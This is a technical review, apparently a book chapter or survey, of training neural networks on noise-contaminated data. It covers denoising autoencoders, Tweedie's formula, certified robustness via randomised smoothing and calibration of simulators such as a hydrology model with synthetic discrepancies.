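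Gagnon names two drawbacks of this robustness. Estimates are less precise when there are no outliers, and the method needs much more computation. Training on contaminated data moves most of that computation to the training stage, since drawing a Student-t error is as easy as drawing a normal one. A real network also has to learn the sharp turn between inputs of 4 and 6 from examples, and large errors may be rare in its training data.

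### Denoising autoencoders

In all these cases the target was a parameter or a class, but it can also be the clean input itself. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into an internal code and then reconstructs the input from the code. If the code is at least as large as the input, the network can succeed by copying, which teaches it nothing useful. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, prevented this by damaging the input first. Each training step has three parts:

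1. A program corrupts the clean input $x$ to give $\tilde x$, for instance by setting a random 25% of the pixels to zero.
2. The encoder turns $\tilde x$ into a code, and the decoder turns the code into a reconstruction.
3. Training adjusts the weights to bring the reconstruction closer to the clean $x$.

The basic idea was about twenty years old by then. In 1987, LeCun had trained networks to restore binary patterns with randomly flipped bits, as had Gallinari and colleagues. They were interested in networks as memories, whereas Vincent and colleagues wanted good internal representations and used denoising only to prepare the layers of a classifier. They did the classifier's final training on undamaged images.

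They tested this on eight image classification tasks, mostly variants of handwritten digits, with 50,000 test images each. Adding corruption to the training procedure lowered the error from 3.46% to 2.80% on plain digits and from 23.00% to 16.68% on digits in front of photographic backgrounds. The error stayed the same on rotated digits and rose slightly, within the margin of error, on a task about convex shapes. On digits in front of random pixels, the denoising method had an error of 10.38%, much worse than the 6.73% of a rival method, the deep belief network. One possible reason is that the autoencoder also had to reconstruct the background, whose pixels cannot be predicted from one another.

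That explanation fits the conditional-mean result. When a pixel is missing, the best reconstruction under squared loss is its average value given the visible pixels, so the network has to learn how pixels depend on each other. The dependencies it learns vary with $q$. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, consider inputs that come in nearly identical pairs. A network that restores one missing input at a time can just copy that input's twin, but if many inputs are missing at once, both twins are often gone and the network has to use other inputs.

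Vincent and colleagues call the corruption process an obvious place to include prior knowledge, but they used generic noise so that the method would work on any data. They also argue that denoising is not equivalent to penalising steep functions, since erasing a quarter of an image is far from weak noise. In their experiments, denoising and a penalty on large weights produced visibly different features.

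### The best denoiser and the density of the data

For Gaussian noise there is a simple formula for the best denoiser. Let $\pi(x)$ be the density of the clean data and $\pi_\sigma(z)$ the density of the noisy data, which is a blurred version of $\pi$:

$$\pi_\sigma(z)=\int \pi(x)\,\mathcal N(z;x,\sigma^2 I)\,dx .$$

Differentiating the normal density with respect to $z$ multiplies it by $(x-z)/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $\pi_\sigma(z)$ turns the integral into an average over the clean inputs that could have produced $z$. These are the steps that *Video prediction using score-based conditional density estimation* (2024) sets out, and they give

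$$\nabla\log\pi_\sigma(z)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[x\,|\,z]-z}{\sigma^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[x\,|\,z]=z+\sigma^2\,\nabla\log\pi_\sigma(z).$$

The result is usually called Tweedie's formula. Robbins published it in 1956 and credited it to Maurice Tweedie, and Miyasawa found it independently in 1961, according to *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (2024).

The gradient of the log density points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. The best denoiser therefore moves each input towards a place where noisy data are more common. The step is longer when the noise is stronger and when the log density is steeper. If the data lie near a surface, the denoiser moves a stray point roughly back towards it.

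Many accounts write the formula with the density $p$ of the clean data, as $x+\sigma^2\nabla\log p(x)$. Alain and Bengio (2012) proved in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* that this version is correct in the limit of weak noise. With stronger noise, it can fail badly. When the clean data and the noise both have variance 1, the exact formula gives $z-z/2=z/2$, as in the scalar example, but the version with the clean density gives $z-z=0$ for every input. At a noise variance of 0.01, the two versions differ by only about 0.01%.

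Alain and Bengio used the link in the opposite direction. Subtracting a trained denoiser's input from its output and dividing by $\sigma^2$ gives an estimate of the gradient, without a formula for the density. The proof assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect training. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, depend on this link. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses Tweedie's formula to explain why learning the gradient amounts to learning to denoise.

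The denoised value is an average, so it need not look like clean data. *Physics Matters in PnP* (2026) describes it as the centre of mass of a distribution over possible clean signals, which is close to the nearest clean signal when the noise is weak. Suppose the clean value is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The best denoiser for an input $z$ and noise level $\sigma$ is then $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$. For an input of 0.2, it returns 0.98 if $\sigma=0.3$, but 0.20 if $\sigma=1$, a value that never occurs in clean data. A denoiser therefore approximately projects inputs back onto the data only when the noise is weak compared with the gaps and curves in the data.

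A trained denoiser also corrects for the noise strength it was trained on, even when the input's noise differs. When trained with $\sigma=1$, it turns a clean input of 1 into 0.76. This matters for photographs, because noise strength varies from picture to picture.

For additive noise of other kinds, *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) gives a more general identity, in which $\pi_q$ is the density of the noisy data:

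$$\nabla\log\pi_q(z)=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\nabla_z\log q(z-x)\,\big|\,z\big].$$

For Gaussian $q$, the term in brackets is proportional to the error $z-x$, so the mean of $x$ can be recovered from the term's average. For Student-t noise, the term shrinks again once the error is large, so the gradient no longer gives the denoised value directly.

### When almost nothing of the input is left

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, studied an extreme case in which noise hides nearly all of each training example. They replaced each pixel of the training images, with probability $\rho$, by a random grey value, but kept the labels correct and the test images clean. At $\rho=0.75$, when people can hardly recognise the images, small networks still classified 80–90% of handwritten digits and 70–80% of clothing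 items and Japanese characters correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy collapsed only as $\rho$ came close to 1.

To explain this, Tahmassebpur and colleagues analysed infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss. Such a network is equivalent to kernel regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, so its output has an explicit formula. They expanded that formula for a small surviving signal, $1-\rho$, and a large number of pixels, $d$. To leading order, the output for class $i$ on a test image $x$ is

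$$f_i(x)\approx b+a\,(1-\rho)\,\frac1d\,x\cdot(m_i-\bar m)+\text{random fluctuation}.$$

Here $m_i$ is the average clean training image of class $i$, $\bar m$ is the average over all classes, and $a$ and $b$ are the same for every class. Apart from the fluctuation, the network picks the class whose template has the largest inner product with the test image. Tahmassebpur and colleagues call this the nearest-class-mean rule. The largest inner product identifies the nearest mean if the class means have equal length. The rule does not depend on the number of layers, the activation function or the exact noise distribution, as long as the noise is independent across pixels and images.

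The network sees only corrupted images, but averaging many of them recovers the class means because the noise cancels out, leaving the faint signal. The conditional-mean formula gives the same rule for Gaussian noise. When the surviving signal is weak enough, each training image's weight is nearly linear in its overlap with the input, so a class affects the answer only through its average image.

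The theory also predicts how much data this takes. The ratio of signal to noise in the output should grow as

$$(1-\rho)^2\,d\,\frac{N}{C},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $C$ the number of classes. Halving the surviving signal thus requires four times as many images. In tests on digits with 97% of the pixels replaced, Tahmassebpur and colleagues varied $N$ and $d$ and found that the ratio grew as the power 1.03 of their product, close to the predicted 1.

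For networks with 2,048 units per layer and 4,000 training images, the template rule matched the average outputs almost exactly at $\rho=0.97$, after its constants were fitted. Below about 90% corruption, the networks began to depart from the rule. The high accuracy at 75% therefore comes from something beyond class averages that the leading-order theory does not describe. Tahmassebpur and colleagues caution that the result does not guarantee robustness on every data set. The class averages in each of their three data sets look different from each other. If two classes had the same average image, the rule could not separate them.

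In a further experiment on digits, Tahmassebpur and colleagues also corrupted the test images and varied the training and test corruption separately. For each level of test corruption, accuracy was highest when the training corruption was about the same. The conditional-mean result predicts this, since the best function for errors from $p$ is the one that assumes $p$. For users who do not know the test corruption, they suggest training at about 65%, the level with the best average accuracy over all test levels from 0 to 100%. That average gives every level equal weight, so the recommendation itself assumes a distribution for the unknown error. Someone who expects mostly light corruption should train with less than 65%.

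## Limits that follow from the theory

When the actual errors differ from the training errors, the function the network is trained to approximate is no longer the best one. A few calculations show how bad the result can get and which errors added noise cannot correct. A guarantee also holds for small errors, but only if the user adds noise again whenever the network is used.

### Errors that training rarely or never produces

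Let $L(\delta)$ be the network's average loss over the clean examples when the error is $\delta$. Suppose that no error is more than $M$ times as likely in use as in training, so that $p(\delta)\le M\,q(\delta)$ everywhere. Since a loss is never negative,

$$J_p(f)=\int L(\delta)\,p(\delta)\,d\delta\;\le\;M\int L(\delta)\,q(\delta)\,d\delta=M\,J_q(f).$$

With $M=3$, for example, the average loss in use is at most three times the average loss under the training errors. *Compositionality in Time Series* (Hagmann, Staniek and Riezler, 2025) proves a version of this bound for two distributions of inputs and traces the observation to Ben-David and Urner. It also proves the converse, that if the density ratio exceeds $M$ somewhere, the loss of some model grows by more than a factor of $M$.

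If $q$ is zero for errors that do occur, no finite $M$ exists and the bound gives no guarantee. For example, suppose the earlier simulator has only two settings, with outputs 10 and 14, and the training errors lie between −1 and 1. An actual error of 2 turns 10 into 12, which never occurs as an input in training, so the network could return anything. An actual error of 4 turns 10 into 14, and the network returns the wrong setting with full confidence. The larger error is harder to notice because 14 is a normal input.

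Even when $q$ covers every error, $M$ can be too large to be useful. Suppose the errors in a 60-day curve are independent and normal, and the training errors have a standard deviation 10% larger than the actual ones. The ratio is highest at zero error, where it equals $1.1^{60}$, or about 300. If the training errors have twice the standard deviation of the actual ones, $M$ is about $10^{18}$. If their standard deviation is even slightly too small, $M$ is infinite, because the ratio grows without limit as the errors get larger. These figures are very pessimistic, since they allow for a network that makes all its mistakes where $q$ is too small.

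*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) also uses a milder condition, which limits the average squared ratio $V^2=\mathbb{E}_q[(p/q)^2]$. If the actual errors in the 60-day curve are 10% stronger than the training errors, $V^2$ is only 3.9. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the average loss in use to $V\approx2$ times the root-mean-square loss in training. For a regression model with $D$ free coefficients and $n$ examples, Ma and colleagues obtain an error proportional to $V^2D/n$, up to logarithmic factors, as if only $n/V^2$ examples were available.

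Their analysis assumes that the same function is correct in training and in use. Training on contaminated data violates this assumption, so more examples from $q$ only bring the network closer to the best function for $q$.

### One direction among many

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Isotropic noise with $\sigma=0.1$, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, has a typical length of $0.1\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx38.8$, but its standard deviation along any single direction chosen in advance is only 0.1.

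Brightening every pixel by 0.013, about three of the 255 steps between black and white, produces a shift of length 5. This is far shorter than the noise, but it is 50 standard deviations of the noise in that direction. The chance that a random noise draw reaches that far in that direction is about 1 in $10^{545}$, so the network never trains on such a shift, however long training lasts.

The same problem affects any error with a fixed pattern. If the pattern has the same average strength per input as the training noise, its length is $\sigma\sqrt n$, or $\sqrt n$ standard deviations of the noise in that direction. That is 7.5 standard deviations for eight weeks of late weekend reporting and 388 for the image. Matching the noise to the strength of the real error therefore does little to cover errors of that size in that direction.

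A network may still handle the brighter image correctly, for instance because its output barely depends on overall brightness. But training with noise only weakly penalizes dependence on brightness. If a linear model has slope $g$ in the brightness direction, the noise adds $0.01g^2$ to its expected squared loss and the shift adds $25g^2$, or 2,500 times as much.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry to explain why tiny, deliberately chosen changes can fool image classifiers. For a linear classifier that gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, the nearest misclassified point is at distance

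$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Ford and colleagues consider the small images of the CIFAR-10 data set, which consist of 3,072 numbers. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ then has a typical length of 5.54. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, there is an error at a distance of just 0.23.

Neural networks are not linear, but the classifiers that Ford and colleagues tested came close to this relation. Training with Gaussian noise moved the nearest errors further away on average. Training on deliberately chosen perturbations moved them even further but improved accuracy under noise less. By the linear formula, moving the nearest error to a distance of 5 would require an error rate under noise of about 1 in $10^{545}$, which is too low for any test to confirm.

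A user who expects changes in brightness can add them to the noise used in training. If each image gets one random brightness shift whose length has a standard deviation of 5, the earlier shift becomes an ordinary one. Giving the noise the same spread in every direction would require $\sigma=5$ in each pixel, which is five times the whole range from black to white and would completely hide the image.

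### A constant offset

In the earlier scalar example, $\theta$ and the measurement noise both have variance 1, and ordinary training leads to the estimate $x/2$. Suppose the instrument now reads 2 too high every time. An estimate $wx$ then has a mean squared error of

$$(1-w)^2+w^2(1+2^2)=(1-w)^2+5w^2 .$$

Adding zero-mean Gaussian noise in training makes $w$ smaller, by the shrinkage formula. The error is lowest at $w=1/6$, which corresponds to added noise of variance 4.

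| Estimate | Error with an offset of 2 | Error with no offset |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$, ordinary training | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| $x/6$, best added Gaussian noise | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| 0, ignoring the data | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| $(x-2)/2$, offset assumed to be 2 | 0.500 | 1.500 |

With an offset of 2, a network trained without added noise has a larger error than one that ignores its input. Training with added noise gives a lower error than either, but still well above the 0.5 that subtracting the offset would achieve. The noise makes the network rely less on its input, but zero-mean noise of any strength doesn't make it learn to subtract 2. The noise level that is best for an offset of 2 raises the error by 44% when there is no offset, and it lowers the error only when the offset is larger than 1.

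Training with noise improves the uncertainty estimates more than the point estimates. With the offset present, the 95% intervals from ordinary training contain the true value only 71% of the time. Training with noise of variance 4 raises this to 95% by widening the intervals, not by correcting the estimates.

Even this caution can disappear when there are many measurements. If they all share the offset, their average approaches $\theta+2$. Independent training noise also averages out, so the network learns to output the average nearly unchanged, and its squared error approaches 4, just as after ordinary training. If the program instead draws one random offset with variance 4 for each training example and adds it to all of that example's measurements, the network learns to divide the average by 5, and the error approaches 0.8. The training errors therefore need the same correlation as the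 real ones.

If the training errors have a mean of 2, the network learns to subtract this offset, but only because the user already knew its size and sign. If the user gets the sign wrong, the estimate becomes $(x+2)/2$ and the error rises to 4.5.

Wutzler (2018), in *Efficient treatment of model discrepancy by Gaussian Processes*, found a similar effect in a small model of soil respiration whose temperature offset was deliberately set to 0.1 instead of 0.3. Wutzler represented the discrepancy with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. This mainly widened the uncertainty in the results, but it also helped locate the fault. Wutzler fitted the model to a data set of 1,000 records, which the wrong offset affected, and another of 10 records. When Wutzler ignored the discrepancy, the misfit appeared in the small data set, so the wrong part of the model looked faulty.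 Including the Gaussian process removed most of that misfit.

### Discrepancies that look like parameter changes

Some errors defeat every training method. Suppose a discrepancy turns the output at $\theta_1$ into exactly the output at $\theta_2$:

$$Y(\theta_1)+\delta=Y(\theta_2).$$

If a discrepancy makes the input under $\theta_1$ identical to the input under $\theta_2$ without one, the network gives the same estimate in both cases. When the two cases are equally common, its mean squared error is at least $(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2/4$, however much data it trains on.

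*Learning about physical parameters* (Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan, 2014) studies this problem using the straight-line simulator from the introduction. The simulator describes a machine that turns effort $x$ into work. The parameter $\theta$ is the machine's efficiency, with a true value of 0.65, and friction causes the gap between the line and the truth. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports what happens when the analysis ignores friction. With 11 observations at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimated efficiency is 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 observations, it is 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012. The true value is three standard deviations from the first estimate and more than six from the second.

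The estimate is too low because friction has much the same effect as a lower efficiency. For efforts between 0.2 and 4, the best straight-line fit to the true curve has a slope of 0.566. Lowering the slope from 0.65 to this value accounts for about 95% of the squared discrepancy. Only the remaining 5%, a slight curvature, can reveal that something other than $\theta$ has changed.

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan then added an unknown smooth discrepancy to the model, modeled as a zero-mean Gaussian process. The posterior became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. O'Hagan explains that for any $\theta$, the model matches reality perfectly if the discrepancy equals the difference between reality and $\theta x$. Unlimited data would reveal the true curve within the observed range, so predictions there improve, but not how to divide the curve between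 $\theta$ and the discrepancy. Predictions far outside the range stay unreliable. According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), the prior for the discrepancy can influence the parameter estimate no matter how much data is collected.

More knowledge about friction helps. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to have zero value and zero slope at zero effort, and to decrease at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, compared their results with a method that instead fixes the average discrepancy over a chosen range of efforts.

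| Assumption about the discrepancy | Estimate, 31 observations | Estimate, 61 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown smooth function | 0.535 | 0.533 |
| Smooth, with the conditions on its shape | 0.641 | 0.638 |
| Average of zero over the whole range | 0.574 | 0.574 |
| Average of zero for efforts up to 1 | 0.629 | 0.629 |
| Correct average over the whole range | 0.650 | 0.650 |

Doubling the data barely changes the values within each row, and the differences between rows come from the assumptions. To get 0.650, the user must already know the average discrepancy at the true efficiency.

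*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) extends the method to discrepancies that depend nonlinearly on the parameter. In a test with 61 observations and a true parameter value of 2.5, the extended method had a mean squared error of 0.00012, compared with 0.29 for the Kennedy–O'Hagan approach. But the test suits the method, because the discrepancy at the true parameter averages exactly zero over the range of the data, as the method assumes by default.

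In contaminated training, $q$ replaces these assumptions. If the program adds errors of the form $-cx^2$ with a random $c$, the network can learn to treat curvature in the input as a sign of friction and raise its estimate of $\theta$ accordingly. Fitting $\theta x-cx^2$ to the true curve gives an efficiency of about 0.64. Isotropic noise contains no such link between curvature and efficiency.

*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends measuring several outputs, or measuring under several operating conditions, because a discrepancy that mimics a parameter change in one may not do so in another.

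### A guarantee for small errors

The strongest positive result about noise concerns a procedure called randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier and build a new one in three steps:

1. A program makes many copies of the input and adds fresh Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ to each.
2. The original classifier labels every copy.
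3. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

Let $p_A>\tfrac12$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input that is shorter than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326\approx1.16$.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the known facts. Changing the input by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The original classifier gives label A to 99% of the old cloud, and the question is how small its share of the new cloud could be. The share is smallest if the remaining 1% lies where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one, which is the region beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. In that case, the share of label A in the new cloud is

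$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{|\delta|}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this share is 63% for a change of length 1, 50% for length 1.16, and 5% for length 2. Everything known about the classifier is consistent with a flat boundary, so $p_A$ alone is not enough to justify a larger radius in any direction.

The guarantee covers every small change, including the worst one an adversary could find, because isotropic noise has the same spread in all directions. But that spread is small compared with the total length of the noise. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has a length of about 194, which is 167 times the guaranteed radius of 1.16. A change of length 1.16 spread equally over all pixels shifts each by less than one of the 255 steps in brightness. The guarantee therefore does not cover brightening the whole image by even one step, although the added noise is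 easily visible.

The radius grows only slowly as $p_A$ increases. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, Cohen and colleagues can certify a radius of only about $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence. Stronger noise extends the radius further but hides more of the image. On ImageNet photographs, raising $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 1 lowered ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%.

A classifier trained only on clean images often mislabels the noisy copies, which makes $p_A$ low, so Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers with the same noise they used for smoothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still lists this dependence on noisy training as a limitation. The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, so a network trained with noise but run once per input does not have it.

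*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends smoothing to inputs that mix continuous and discrete values, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points to a general method for other noise distributions. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing because its guarantees hold only with high probability and require thousands of network runs per image. It instead limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes, which gives a deterministic guarantee.

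For simulators, the most relevant extension is *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which averages a network's numerical output over noisy copies and limits how far that average can move. A simple bound shows what to expect. If the estimates always lie in a range of width $W$, a change $\delta$ to the input moves the average by at most

$$W\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{|\delta|}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right).$$

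For a change of length $\sigma/2$, the bound is 20% of the range. For eight weeks of late weekend reporting, with noise of the same daily strength, it is 99.98% of the range, so it rules out almost nothing. Bounds that use the mean and variance of the network's output, as in the 2026 paper, can be tighter, but they too apply only up to a certain size of change.

### Making the training distribution broader

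If a narrow $q$ misses the real error, the user can broaden it by making the errors stronger or by adding more kinds of error. How well this works depends on which of the two the user does.

Increasing the training noise soon hides the signal. In the simulator with two settings, raising the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 20 lowers the probability of the first setting, given an input of 11, from 98% to 50.2%. The network then returns about 1.5 for every plausible input, which is its best guess without any data, so it is robust only because it no longer uses its input.

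Adding more kinds of error does less harm. Suppose the program picks one of $K$ error types at random for each training example, and the real errors follow one of them. Then $q$ is at least $1/K$ times the density of that type, so $M$ is at most $K$, however many inputs there are. A stronger result holds for a network that returns a posterior. With enough data and capacity, its average loss $-\log g(\theta\,|\,z)$ is at most $\ln K$ higher than if it had trained on the correct type alone. With 20 types, the extra loss is at most 3.0.

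Even that increase in loss can exceed the reduction the data provide. In the simulator with two equally likely settings, perfect knowledge of the setting lowers this loss by only $\ln 2\approx0.69$. The actual increase is small when the network can identify the error type from the input. The guarantee also applies only to error types on the list.

A long list does not separate discrepancies from parameter changes either. Suppose the efficiency of the simple machine has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and the training errors include random changes of slope with the same standard deviation. The posterior standard deviation never falls below 0.07, however many observations there are. This is correct if such errors occur, but otherwise the user loses precision that more data would have provided.

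Byun, Yoon and Chang (2026), in *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration*, show how wide prediction bands can become in practice. They trained a network on simulated epidemics with many kinds of smooth random discrepancy and applied it to the 2010 measles outbreak in Malawi. They then ran the simulator with the most probable 90% of the parameter values that the network proposed. The resulting band contained the reported count in every week with at least 300 cases, but it averaged 6,079 cases wide. A standard Kennedy–O'Hagan analysis gave a band 3,527 cases wide that missed about 3% of those weeks. Byun and colleagues also mention weakly identified parameters as a cause of wide bands, so the training errors need not explain all of the extra width. They add a step that narrows the band by checking its predictions on further synthetic data, but that step also relies on simulated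 discrepancies.

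## Simulation studies: adding synthetic discrepancies to simulator output

In 2020, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested contaminated training for simulator calibration on artificial data with known parameters, and published an expanded version in 2022. In 2026, Byun and colleagues replaced the network's single estimates with a posterior distribution and added a step that adjusts the width of its prediction bands. Both groups also applied their methods to real data.

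### From simulator runs to a trained network

A slow simulator makes standard Bayesian calibration impractical, because the usual algorithm evaluates the simulator hundreds of thousands of times for each data set. Statisticians therefore often build an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator's output. Bhatnagar and colleagues skip the emulator and learn the reverse relationship, from output to parameters:

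1. The modeller spreads $n$ parameter settings evenly over the plausible ranges and runs the simulator once at each.
2. For each setting, a program draws $n_d$ random error curves that differ in size and smoothness.
3. The program adds each curve to the output for that setting, which gives $n\times n_d$ contaminated series.
4. A network learns to return the original parameters from the contaminated series.
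5. The modeller gives the trained network the real observations.

The network processes the series forwards and backwards with a kind of memory called LSTM (long short-term memory), then passes the result through four ordinary layers. The errors stay the same on every pass through the data, unlike in Bishop's procedure, so a large network could memorise some of them. Bhatnagar and colleagues guard against this with dropout, a penalty on large weights and early stopping. All three also make the network less sensitive to its input, so the network's tolerance of errors may not come from the contaminated data alone.

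The uncertainty intervals come from retraining only the last layer, with a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For the upper limit of a 95% interval, for example, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 39 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The output that minimizes this loss is a value that the parameter exceeds in only 2.5% of cases. The same method gives the lower limit and the median, which serves as the point estimate.

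### Choosing the error curves

The error curves come from a Gaussian process, which gives the errors at any set of times a joint normal distribution. Its covariance function determines how large the errors are and how closely the error at one time resembles the error at another. With mean zero and times $s$ and $t$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\delta_s,\delta_t)=\zeta\,\mathbf 1(s=t)+\kappa\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{|s-t|^2}{\phi^2}\right).$$

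The smooth part of the error has variance $\kappa$, and $\phi$ sets how slowly it changes. The term with $\zeta$ adds independent noise at each time. With $\phi=100$, smooth errors 50 time steps apart have a correlation of 0.78, while those 200 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.02.

The published formula differs from this one in two places. It uses the errors where it should use the times, which is evidently a misprint, and it does not square $\phi$. Without the square, the correlation at $\phi=300$ would fall to 37% after only 17 steps. But Bhatnagar and colleagues describe the curves with the largest $\phi$ as a shift of the whole series, which requires the square. Training with the formula as printed would therefore use errors that fluctuate much faster than the text recommends.

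They advise drawing $\phi$ from a wide range, with a lower limit between 1% and 10% of the series length and an upper limit between 60% and 70%. Small values produce local wiggles, and large ones move nearly the whole series up or down. For $\kappa$ and $\zeta$, the modeller has to guess how large the smooth and independent errors might be, again preferably with generous limits.

This advice broadens the training error distribution $q$ only in size and smoothness. The curves are as likely to be positive as negative, and their typical size is the same at every time, so they do not favour a steady undercount or a sudden change in reporting. Bhatnagar and colleagues call relaxing the assumption of constant behaviour over time perhaps the most important direction for future work, and they suggest mixing in error patterns based on scientific knowledge of the particular problem.

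### A test with known parameters

Their artificial simulator produces a smooth curve with one peak at 480 time points. With $u_t$ running from −2 to 2, the output is

$$Y_t(\theta)=0.3+A\,e^{-(u_t-c)^2/w},\qquad w=\theta_3+0.1,\quad c=\theta_2-0.5,\quad A=\frac{0.3+\theta_1}{\sqrt{2\pi w}}.$$

The three parameters lie between 0 and 1 and control the curve's overall scale, the position of the peak and its width. With all three at 0.5, the peak rises 0.41 above the baseline of 0.3.

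Bhatnagar and colleagues ran this simulator at 200 settings and added 30 error curves to each output, one at a time, which gave 6,000 series. They trained on 4,800 of these and used the rest for tuning. The errors were smooth, with standard deviations from 0.001 to 0.05 and $\phi$ between 10 and 300. They tested on 50 new settings with 30 new errors each. These errors had standard deviations from 0.005 to 0.045, up to 11% of the height of a mid-sized peak, and $\phi$ between 50 and 250. Both test ranges therefore fell within the training ranges.

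The 2020 version compares the method with three others. The first is nearly the same network, but its intervals come from dropout, which means running it repeatedly with random units switched off. The second is a random forest, an average of many decision trees, trained on the same contaminated series. The third is a Bayesian Kennedy–O'Hagan analysis with an emulator. The 2022 version adds the same analysis with the true simulator in place of the emulator. The emulator-based analysis took about 10 hours per data set, so Bhatnagar and colleagues ran both Bayesian versions on only 50 of the 1,500 series. The table shows root-mean-square errors for $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$, and the coverage of 95% intervals.

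| Method | Series | Errors | Interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, retrained last layer | 1,500 | 0.056, 0.043, 0.034 | 92%, 93%, 93% |
| Network, dropout intervals | 1,500 | 0.053, 0.042, 0.030 | 80%, 89%, 95% |
| Random forest | 1,500 | 0.094, 0.051, 0.048 | 82%, 95%, 96% |
| Bayesian, emulator | 50 | 0.248, 0.192, 0.207 | 100%, 28%, 30% |
| Bayesian, true simulator | 50 | 0.053, 0.041, 0.036 | 86%, 82%, 52% |

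Always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.26, so the emulator-based analysis gave almost no information about $\theta_1$. Its emulator could not reproduce the tallest peaks. When the true simulator replaces the emulator, the errors fall to the network's level. The network's large lead in accuracy over the usual approach therefore comes from avoiding a poor emulator and is little evidence of how well it handles discrepancies.

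The Bayesian intervals, however, contain $\theta_3$ only 52% of the time, even with the true simulator. Bhatnagar and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating parameters from discrepancy. That difficulty alone should make intervals wide, not too narrow, because 95% intervals cover 95% of true values on average if the model and the priors are right. A likelier cause is the form of the assumed errors. The Bayesian analysis used a covariance function suited to rough, jagged curves, which treats successive changes in the error as nearly independent. In the smooth test errors, each change is almost the same as the one before, so the analysis counted the same evidence many times. The network had trained on smooth errors like those in the test, so only the Bayesian analysis faced a discrepancy it had not modelled correctly.

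Bhatnagar and colleagues also doubled and quadrupled the largest test errors. The error in $\theta_1$ rose from 0.056 to 0.092 and then 0.142, and the average interval widened from 0.20 to 0.34 and then 0.47, while coverage stayed between 92% and 97% for all three parameters. But each time they also raised the limits of the training errors and trained a new network. The experiment therefore shows how larger errors affect the estimates when the modeller expects them, but not what happens when the real errors are larger than any in the training data.

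None of the five methods is a network trained on clean output, so the table doesn't show how much the contamination helped. The tests also don't include any form of error that was absent from training. The obvious one to add for this simulator is a late peak, which looks exactly like a larger $\theta_2$.

### Calibrating a river model

Timing was part of the problem in the real application. WRF-Hydro extends a widely used weather model to simulate how rain runs off the land and into rivers. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared 400 runs, each of which took a few hours on hundreds of processors, with 480 hourly flow values from the Iowa River at Wapello for 9 to 28 April 2013. They estimated five parameters, which govern the roughness of the channel and the land surface, deep drainage, infiltration and the sideways movement of water through soil. None of the 400 runs matched the observed peak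 in both height and timing.

To choose the size of the training errors, they looked at how far the runs lay from the observations. For the middle half of the runs, the typical gap was between 10,292 and 21,670 cubic feet per second, and they gave the smooth errors standard deviations from 5,000 to 15,000. This is a practical way to get a rough scale, but it probably overstates the discrepancy because most of the runs also had the wrong parameters.

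The 95% intervals from the network and the emulator-based Bayesian analysis did not overlap for three of the five parameters. With each parameter's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the network's interval for the soil's sideways conductivity was 0.24 to 0.31, while the Bayesian one was 0.495 to 0.507.

There are no true parameter values to compare the estimates with, so Bhatnagar and colleagues ran WRF-Hydro at 100 settings taken from each method's intervals. The runs based on the network followed the rise and peak of the flood more closely, although they slightly overestimated the peak. Both sets of runs missed the flow before and after the flood. This check used the same data that both methods had used for their estimates, and a closer fit does not prove that the parameters are better, as the example of the machine with friction showed.

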